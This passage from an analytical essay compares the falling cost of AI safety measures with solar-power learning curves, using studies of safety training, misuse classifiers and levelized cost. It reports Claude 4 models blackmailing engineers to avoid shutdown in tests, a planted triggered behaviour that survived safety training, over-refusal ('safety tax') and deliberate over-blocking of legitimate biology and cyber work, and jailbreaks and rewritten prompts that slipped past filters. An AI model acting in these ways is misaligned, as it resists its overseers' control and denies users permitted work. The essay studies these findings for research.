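| Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

Correcting false answers took about the same amount of computing at every model size, while correcting stated dispositions took more computing in larger models, though the increase was less than proportional to size. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because the interval includes values above and below 1. Two more training runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83 but did not settle the question.

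The exponent for false answers partly reflects the models' error rates before correction. The smallest model initially chose the false answer 53 percent of the time, and the largest only 12 percent, which was already close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The 0.09 differs from −0.05 because it was calculated with a looser rule for deciding when a model had met the target. The exponent for dispositions barely changed under a similar test. In a repeat on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, both exponents were again below 1, although the one for dispositions depended heavily on the smallest model.

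The exponents also rose toward the top of the size range. For false answers, the estimated exponent was 0.63 among models with at least 7 billion parameters, with a very wide interval. Canale proves that such a rise must occur if the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose one problem initially adds 90 units to the burden and another adds 10, and these amounts grow with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. Over the first tenfold increase in size, the total burden grows with an exponent of 0.65. Over the third, it grows with an exponent of 1.10, because the initially smaller problem now accounts for most of the burden. A researcher who had seen only the small models would have forecast that the burden would keep shrinking relative to model size.

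Hidden behavior was much harder to correct. Canale trained models of five sizes to express hatred whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behavior at every size with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale counted only the computing used for correction, not the effort of finding the failures, which may matter most for problems of this kind.

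Canale makes "no claim about which regime holds for current frontier models", and the limited evidence supports that caution. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the tests offered only two possible answers. Each behavior had only one training method, except that the method for the hidden behavior had two versions.

### Size and excess refusals

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) measured a different effect of safety training and found no such benefit from size. The researchers gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They defined the safety tax as a model's refusal rate on sensitive questions, such as those about religious tolerance, minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent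 of the harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points.

Across the 17 safety-trained models of known size, the rank correlation between size and this tax was 0.169 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.517). The highest tax, 37.6 points, was in a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for Arabic. GPT-5 had a tax near zero and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions. In one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 percent over three successive stages of training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe, not the number of parameters, determines the tax.

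With only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Its tax also counts refusals to answer, so it measures willingness and not ability. When a model refused, its internal probabilities for the possible answers were often closer to the survey results than the answers it gave freely. Canale's findings can still hold, because he used one recipe at every size, while the 17 models differed in both size and recipe. A larger model trained with a different recipe therefore won't necessarily have a lower tax.

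### Whether the tax is negative

If safety training makes models more useful, there is no loss of capability to reduce. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Bai and colleagues, who wrote that their methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models". The essay adds that the leading developers all adopted training with human feedback, probably for competitive reasons and not out of concern for safety. It also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and safety.

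In these cases, training for helpfulness alone might have done as much. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly the same text. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model with these documents chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the model with no added documents.

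After identical further training, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven tests of capability, and versions with the added documents averaged slightly less, at 0.45 to 0.47. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't know how much of the difference was chance. They also note that other researchers had chosen the ordinary text partly because it produced high scores on some of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores.

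Sun, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern, although two of their models improved. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 on a programming test before safety training and 33.7 after it, when the training included reasoning problems. When they trained the model only for safety, it scored 30.1, and its mathematics score also fell below its starting level. The reasoning problems therefore accounted for at least some of the capability that the full method preserved.

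Another commenter on the essay objected that higher capability doesn't prove the tax is negative. If a company could have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else, it still gave up the difference for safety. The essayists replied that an alignment technique might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability. That is possible, and human feedback may once have been an example. But so far the evidence shows only that training that includes safety can make a model more useful overall. In the experiments that came closest to isolating the safety part, that part reduced capability.

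Even a real negative tax would not fit a learning curve because, as Canale points out, a negative cost has no logarithm.

### Whether safety work carries over to the next model

A developer who pretrains a new model has to repeat the safety training, but can reuse data, methods and knowledge from earlier models. That reuse is the most plausible source of learning by doing in AI safety. Anthropic has published some evidence on this for its Claude models.

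In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was on ordinary conversations, while in the tests the models used software tools and acted on their own. Training on conversations had been sufficient when people used the models mostly for chat, but it did not cover this new use.

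The researchers then compared ways to fix the problem in one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of their test scenarios. They measured training text in tokens, or short pieces of words.

| Training text | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better explanations of the AI's choices | About 30 million | 3% |
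| More of the improved scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About the same as with 85 million |

Training on the advice achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit of its behavior. This is the clearest case of reaching a fixed safety target with fewer resources, at least in the amount of training text. The reduction came from research on a single model. Research also produced most of the savings on solar modules and batteries. The figure leaves out the cost of the research and of writing the advice. An AI model drafted and then revised each answer, and when the researchers skipped the final revision, misbehavior rose to 19 percent.

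Later models did better on the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, while Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed, yet in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score perfectly and still misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover. Once models score perfectly, the test also can't measure further progress.

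The effects of safety training also have to last through the rest of a model's training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. In its work on AI agents that carry out alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted through later training. They could also add the documents at the end of pretraining, using a tenth as much text, with nearly the same result (15.2 percent bad choices instead of 13.2). A developer could therefore apply the same documents to an existing model without starting over. None of these studies measured how much new safety work the next generation of models needed, which a learning curve would require.

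### Why no series exists for frontier models

To measure how much capability a model loses to safety training, researchers need the version from before that training, which developers rarely publish for their leading models. Some open models lack it too. Canale's repeat study stopped at 14 billion parameters because the developer had not released that version of the next Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion.

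Developers often have no clear "before" measurement to publish. DeepSeek's description of R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, includes a training stage meant to improve the model's helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. If developers also add documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues recommend, safety training begins before there is a finished model to use for comparison.

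The safety target also keeps changing. Safety training for chatbots mostly concerned what the model would write, while the Claude tests concerned what a model would do with access to email and other tools. Developers also have to defend against new jailbreaks. A change in the capability lost to safety training could therefore reflect a change in the target, just as nuclear plants became more expensive partly because safety requirements changed.

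Canale's protocol for measuring the burden addresses several of these problems. It requires at least five model sizes with the same training recipe, a fixed limit on harmful behavior, and limits on false refusals and lost capability, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. To track the burden over time, a developer would also have to apply the same targets to each new generation. To isolate the capability lost to safety training, it would need a second version of each model, trained in the same way but without the safety data. Each version of the small models that Tice and colleagues built took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

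## The computing cost of filters against misuse

A developer can measure a filter's computing cost separately by running the same model with and without it. Anthropic has published the relative computing cost of four successive versions of one filter, along with how often each refused requests and how often testers defeated it. That cost fell by a factor of almost 29 in about a year. Among the costs of AI safety, this one comes closest to following a falling curve like those of solar power and batteries.

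### The starting point in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter meant to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter is based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what a model may discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude models used the rules to write many sample prompts and answers, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's response.

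An early prototype of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people to find a universal jailbreak. It also refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing, so the researchers revised it. They tested the revised version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. 86 percent of these succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

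The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant.

### Three redesigns

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared this design with three later ones. They set the original's computing cost at 100. To measure robustness, they paid outside testers to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". These were attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

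| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

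The original design could miss responses that look harmless on their own and are recognizably dangerous only when read with the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response in the context of the prompt. This classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. The original design had used an even smaller model to check responses, so the change increased the computing power the filter needed by 50 percent.

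The next design cut the cost by checking most traffic less thoroughly. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which makes the decision. The cheap classifier can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The average cost of this arrangement, called a cascade, is:

cost per exchange = c₁ + f × c₂

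Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and strong classifiers, and f is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on to the strong one. In Anthropic's system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so the cascade cost about 43 percent as much as running the strong classifier on everything. Anthropic also switched the strong classifier to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software that runs the classifiers more efficient. Together with the cascade, these changes cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

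In a cascade, the strong classifier checks only the exchanges that the lightweight one flags. The researchers set the lightweight classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, but an attacker could still look for new ones that it misses.

### Reusing the model's own computation

The last redesign replaced the low-compute classifier with an activation probe, which uses activations, the numbers the model already computes for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange appears.

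Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the saving with a model that has 27 billion parameters and 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

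Training such a probe is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it. A dangerous exchange may begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. The researchers changed the training to give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores for harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not block a response. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed around 1.4 percent of the harmful ones, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

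The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to the Haiku 4.5 classifier for a second score. A weighted average of the two scores then determines the outcome. This system uses about one-eighth as much computing as the cascade of two classifiers.

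An earlier Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the main model. It gave the probe an illustrative computing overhead of 0.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for a large separate classifier. The researchers could not publish the actual overheads because these would have revealed commercially sensitive details of the models. The 2026 paper likewise gives only relative overheads for its four systems.

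### What produced the fall

The method that Kavlak and colleagues used for solar modules also works here, and it is simpler because each change multiplied the whole cost. The share of the fall due to each change is:

share = ln(cost before / cost after) / ln(150 / 3.5)

The calculation starts from 150 because the exchange classifier used the most computation of any of the designs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that updating the strong classifier cut its computation to a third, which by itself would have lowered the figure to 50. The cascade accounts for the rest of the fall to 27.8.

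| Change | Cost before | Cost after | Times cheaper | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer base model and more efficient software | 150 | 50 | 3.0 | 29% |
| Cheap classifier screens traffic first | 50 | 27.8 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Probe replaces the cheap classifier | 27.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 55% |

Simple subtraction would instead attribute 68 percent of the reduction to the newer base model and 17 percent to the probe, only because the model came first, when there was more computation to remove.

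The shares are approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the strong classifier used 50 units of compute, a cascade with the reported proportions would use 22, not 27.8. Working backward from the totals for the last two systems gives about 64 for the strong classifier in both cases. The update would then have cut its compute by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3. On that basis, the newer model and software account for about 23 percent of the fall, the cascade for 22 percent and the probe still for 55 percent.

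By the same figures, almost nine-tenths of the saving in the last step came from replacing the cascade's first classifier with a probe that needs almost no computation. That classifier had accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's computation because it read everything. The rest of the saving came from sending 5.5 percent of traffic to the strong classifier instead of 10 percent.

More than two-thirds of the fall therefore came from redesigning the filter. Anthropic develops small models mainly to sell them, so the filter benefited from the newer base model much as solar manufacturers benefited from the semiconductor industry's cheap silicon. The paper does not separate the effect of the model from that of the software, so the exact size of this benefit is unknown.

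None of the savings clearly depended on how much traffic the filters had screened. Attacks on the original design did expose the weakness that led to the exchange classifier, and the researchers could reuse training data from one version to the next, but this experience came mostly from research and paid testing. A company that had never served a customer could have built the same probe, though it would have had less evidence about how often the probe interrupts ordinary users.

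The largest saving also can't be repeated. Once the first check uses almost no computation, nearly all the remaining computation is the strong classifier's work on 5.5 percent of traffic. Developers can make that classifier more efficient or send it fewer exchanges, but they have already removed nearly all the computation used to screen the other traffic.

### Whether protection stayed the same

A cost curve should track the cost of a constant level of protection, and on the published figures protection improved while the cost fell. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query dropped by 73 percent from the original design to the final system, but the counts are small. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the original design, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 against the cascade and 1 in 198,000 against the final system.

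If the final system had been no better than the original, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three later designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. Reading the prompt and response together probably helped, and adding the probe did no obvious harm. It is still uncertain whether the probe made the system more robust.

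The tests also changed. The systems protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems the researchers replaced half of the questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made serious attacks easier to find, so the comparison may understate the improvement. However, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

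False refusals on live traffic fell by 32 percent, from the 0.073 percent of requests that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured for the original design to 0.050 percent for the final system. The two designs in between refused fewer requests than the final system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but it compares two different measures. The 0.38 percent was an increase in the refusal rate estimated from 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05 percent is the share of all requests that the new filter flagged during a month of live traffic.

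These rates may include some correct refusals, and they depend on how strict the developers make each classifier. The researchers compared the first two designs with each set to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Fixing the refusal rate is sensible, like fixing removal at 90 percent when comparing scrubbers, but a full cost curve would also have to fix the share of attacks that get through.

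### Why published overheads do not match

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 percent to computing costs, down from 23.7 percent. This roughly matches the relative costs, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is 0.8. However, the 1 percent is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the original estimate. The overhead is a percentage of the cost of running the protected model, so a filter that costs $1 per million tokens adds 20 percent to a model that costs $5 to run and 4 percent to one that costs $25. A developer could therefore report a falling overhead without improving its filter.

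Other companies' figures differ even more in what they include. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content violates it. In some launches, this reasoning took up to 16 percent of "total compute". OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy use of the tool, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Besides weapons, the tool covers subjects such as self-harm, and it also checks generated images and video step by step.

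OpenAI does not define "total compute." If it means the model and its safeguards together, 16 percent of the total is 19 percent on top of the model alone, which is close to Anthropic's original 23.7 percent. If the total also includes other work, the two figures are not comparable.

Even figures from the same company can differ. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the cost of the company's bioweapons classifiers at close to 5 percent of total inference costs for some models. He gives the figure partly to explain why competitors might be tempted to drop their filters. The essay doesn't say which models or classifiers he meant. It appeared in January 2026, the same month Anthropic's researchers published the new design. The new system had only just finished a trial in which it scored live traffic, so he may have been describing the earlier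 cascade, which at 27.8 percent of the original cost would have added about 6.6 percent to the cost of running the original model.

A more recent figure leaves out some of the hardware. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a large model from Reflection AI. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output per second by only 0.6 percent, but it ran on an additional chip. If the model ran on 16 such chips, the extra one would add about 6 percent to the hardware, ten times the reported slowdown. One chip may be able to serve a larger installation, which would make the share smaller.

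| Source | Reported cost | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 23.7% | Computing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 16% | "Total compute" in some launches |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Close to 5% | Total inference costs of some Claude models |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | About 1% | Computing for Claude Opus 4 alone |
| Alfano and colleagues, November 2026 | 0.6% | Output per second, with one extra chip |

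These percentages come from three companies and describe filters with different purposes on models of different sizes, so their steep fall over time is not good evidence of a learning curve. Only the relative computing costs of Anthropic's four designs are directly comparable, and they exclude other expenses, such as staff and testing.

### Cheap probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind's experience shows that a very cheap filter can provide less protection than its average score suggests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a filter based on a full language model. The work informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini, its main commercial model.

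Older kinds of probe failed badly on long inputs. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a hundred of them. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 1 and every other token 0. The average over a million tokens is 0.0001, which looks harmless. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but it would also flag many harmless prompts, because a single wrongly scored token among the million would be enough. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that average the scores over short stretches of text and use the highest average.

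| Filter | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest score only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| New probe, highest short average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 6.1% | 0.7% |

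Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times more expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' fast memory. The new probe needs only short training examples. A developer might report the same low inference overhead for a probe that misses 88 percent of attacks in long inputs as for one that misses 1 percent.

The new probe was weaker against harmful requests that another AI model had rewritten to disguise them. It missed 42 percent of these, compared with 21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall scores were much closer, with weighted errors of 2.6 percent for the probe and 2.0 percent for Gemini, because the researchers counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product in which nearly all requests are harmless, but the probe, which uses ten thousand times less computing,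 does not protect as well against someone trying to get past the filter.

Kramár and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with a cascade, in which the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain ones. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. The work shows that large savings are also possible with another company's model and a different kind of misuse, but it is not independent confirmation because it drew on Anthropic's 2025 study of probes and cascades.

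Running a probe in a commercial service also takes engineering work. As *Undercurrent* (2026) explains, the software that serves a model processes pieces of many users' requests in a single pass, and the arrangement changes at every step, so the probe's software has to track which numbers belong to which request. *Undercurrent* is a free tool that does this for a widely used serving system. Later developers may therefore skip some of the work, although they still have to train their own probes.

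### Wider filters in 2026

The original Constitutional Classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons questions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it much broader filters. When a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic has announced how often this happens but not how much computing the filters use, so the published computing figures end with the earlier, narrower filters.

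Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later published a list of what the cyber filter should block. For example, developing malware is always prohibited, and authorized testing of a company's defenses is prohibited for now. Debugging and fixing known flaws should be allowed, although the filter sometimes blocks them.

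According to The Hacker News (2026), the filters activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 0.05 percent of requests, because a session may contain many requests and the 5 percent includes correct blocks. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each affected session had one block, blocks in 5 percent of sessions would affect 0.25 percent of requests.

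The effect was much larger in the subjects that the filters covered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93 percent when the weaker model answered the blocked questions, and 56 percent when the testers counted those questions as failures. False refusals can therefore be rare on average and still severely affect a small group of users, such as biologists.

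Researchers at Amazon had reported a technique for getting around the cyber filter, and in late June Anthropic added a classifier to block that technique. It succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted its filters to new threats.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85 percent fewer interventions on biology questions. The researchers had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Some of the improvement was probably learning, but much of it came from relaxing an intentionally broad rule, because Anthropic had chosen to launch with almost all biology questions blocked. The filter still blocked professional work in fields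 such as virology and toxicology.

A new version, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Yet Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin for this model because of its greater cyber abilities, and that the model's filters were still more likely to be triggered than those of Claude Opus 5. Developers therefore have a reason to block more as models become more capable, even though better classifiers reduce false refusals.

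The acceptable false alarm rate also differs by task. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5 percent of harmless records of AI agents at work. At that setting, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text. Anthropic's weapons filter flags about 0.05 percent of requests. The two rates are measured in different units, but a probe set to flag up to 5 percent of harmless records is clearly not the same product as Anthropic's filter.

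### Why no learning rate can be calculated

To turn Anthropic's figures into a learning rate, a researcher would need to know how many times the total amount of screened traffic doubled between the first design and the last. Anthropic has not published this. The cost fell by a factor of 28.6, so the learning rate would be:

learning rate = 1 − 28.6^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of doublings. The answer depends almost entirely on the missing figure.

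| Doublings of screened traffic | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 15 | 20% |

Any of these values of n could be right, partly because the count starts so close to zero. Anthropic began using the bioweapons classifier commercially in mid-2025. Placing the first data point after one day of traffic rather than one month would add several doublings before January 2026. Solar modules don't have this problem because the line can be fitted over decades of production.

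There is also no agreed unit for traffic. Measuring it in requests would give a different learning rate from measuring it in tokens, just as measuring battery production in cells gives a different rate from measuring it in kilowatt-hours.

Four designs are too few to establish a trend. One raised the computing cost by half, and another produced more than half of the later fall. A trend line would mostly reflect the invention of a usable probe, and it would forecast similar savings in future, which there is no reason to expect. The published costs also predate the filters' expansion to most of biology and much of cybersecurity, so later figures would be for a different product.

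Anthropic has published one relevant count, of traffic its filter did not screen. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapons classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If Anthropic can count those exchanges, it can presumably count the ones its classifiers do check. Publishing that total each year, along with the computing cost per million tokens at a fixed rate of missed attacks and false refusals, would provide the data needed for a learning curve.

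## Levelized cost of electricity and the full cost of a safeguard

The computing figures for filters leave out much of a filter's full cost, including the work of building it and the harmless requests it blocks. Energy researchers met a similar problem with solar power, because the price of a module is a poor guide to the cost of the electricity. They first widened the measure to cover all of a plant's costs over its lifetime, then added the costs it causes elsewhere on the grid.

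### The formula and a worked example

A gas plant may be cheap to build but needs fuel every day, while a solar plant costs almost nothing to run once it is built. To compare them, analysts use the levelized cost of electricity (LCOE), which is a plant's discounted lifetime cost divided by its discounted lifetime output:

LCOE = [Σ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ)/(1 + r)^t] / [Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)^t]

For each year t, I is the money spent on building, M is the money spent on upkeep, F is the money spent on fuel, and E is the electricity produced. The discount rate r, which gives less weight to later years, is usually the plant's cost of capital, meaning the interest on its loans and the return its owners expect. The LCOE is the constant price at which the plant's discounted sales would exactly cover its discounted costs, so the formula discounts electricity as well as costs.

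If the owner pays for construction at the start, and upkeep and output stay the same for n years, a plant without fuel costs has a simpler formula:

LCOE = [K × r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + M] / E

K is now the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, and the fraction after it converts that cost into equal yearly payments, as in a mortgage.

Suppose a solar plant costs $900 per kilowatt to build and $15 per kilowatt a year to maintain, and lasts 25 years. Its capacity factor, the average output as a share of the maximum, is 20 percent. Each kilowatt then produces 0.20 × 8,760 hours = 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.752 megawatt-hours (MWh). At a discount rate of 7 percent, the $900 becomes $77.23 a year:

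($77.23 + $15) / 1.752 = about $53 per MWh

At 4 percent, the yearly payment is $57.61 and the LCOE is about $41, with the same panels and sunshine. To reach $41 at 7 percent, the builder would have to cut the construction cost from $900 to about $670. Both rates are realistic, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) assumes 4 to 7 percent for large solar plants, and a life of 25 years, in its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026).

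### Solar power in 2025

Solar electricity did not get cheaper in 2025, even though the equipment did. Dardour and colleagues, at the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), put the global average LCOE at $44 per MWh, unchanged from 2024. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* instead reports a rise of about 1 percent, from $43, but rounding could explain the discrepancy. BloombergNEF found a clearer increase for plants whose panels do not track the sun. Their LCOE rose to $39, although BloombergNEF had forecast $35, according to PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw 'anomalous' 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026). Solar was still far cheaper than new gas plants, whose LCOE was $102.

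According to Dardour and colleagues, the average cost of building a solar plant fell by about 6 percent, to $667 per kilowatt, but capital became more expensive and capacity factors fell slightly. A small rise in the discount rate is enough to cancel a fall of that size in building costs. With their average capacity factor of 16 percent, annual upkeep of $15 per kilowatt and a 25-year life, the LCOE is about $44 per megawatt-hour at a discount rate of 5 percent. A plant that cost 6 percent more to build would have the same LCOE at a rate of about 4.4 percent.

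Location matters for the same reason. The average LCOE ranged from $35 in India to $65 in Germany. Dardour and colleagues attribute 56 percent of the variation in financing costs to national economic conditions and 24 percent to the technology. A learning curve based on LCOE would therefore mix improvements in solar technology with changes in interest rates, and in 2025 it would have shown no progress.

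### The value of electricity at different hours

Utilities adopted levelized cost when regulators set their prices and wanted a simple rule for choosing between plants. Those plants mostly ran day and night, so a megawatt-hour was worth about the same from any of them. Wind and solar plants produce when the weather allows. In *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, Joskow (2011) argued that levelized cost is the wrong way to compare wind and solar with plants that operators can switch on when needed, because electricity prices change from hour to hour. A megawatt-hour at noon, when solar panels across a region are producing, can be worth much less than one at dusk.

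A longer draft of the paper (Joskow 2010) gives an example in which electricity sells for $90 per MWh during 3,000 peak hours a year and $40 during the other 5,760. One plant is controllable and runs 90 percent of the time. The other depends on the weather and has a capacity factor of 30 percent. Their levelized costs are almost equal, but how their profits compare depends on when the second plant produces.

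| Plant | LCOE per MWh | Average price received per MWh | Yearly profit per megawatt of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | $58.1 | $59.0 | $7,680 |
| Weather-dependent, no output in peak hours | $57.1 | $40.0 | −$44,880 |
| Weather-dependent, 19% of output in peak hours | $57.1 | $49.5 | −$19,880 |
| Weather-dependent, all output in peak hours | $57.1 | $90.0 | $86,520 |

Joskow was thinking of wind in the unprofitable cases, since in many places it blows mostly at night. He expected levelized cost to make solar look worse than it was, because the sun shines when demand is high. But he noted that prices might peak after the sunlight had begun to fade.

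Solar power has since grown enough to change those prices. Gas Outlook (2026) describes grids in California, South Australia, the European Union and China with so much clean power at certain hours that prices turn negative and plants have to cut their output. Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, told PV Tech that solar projects were becoming riskier because of these cuts and because solar plants tend to push down the price of their own electricity. A midday megawatt-hour is still the same amount of energy, but it has lost value as the industry has produced more of them, and a learning curve doesn't show that loss because it records only the falling cost.

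### Costs on the rest of the grid

Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues (2013) tried to express the same problem as a cost. Their paper, *System LCOE*, starts with a plant's LCOE and adds the costs the plant imposes on the rest of the grid, which it divides into balancing, grid and profile costs.

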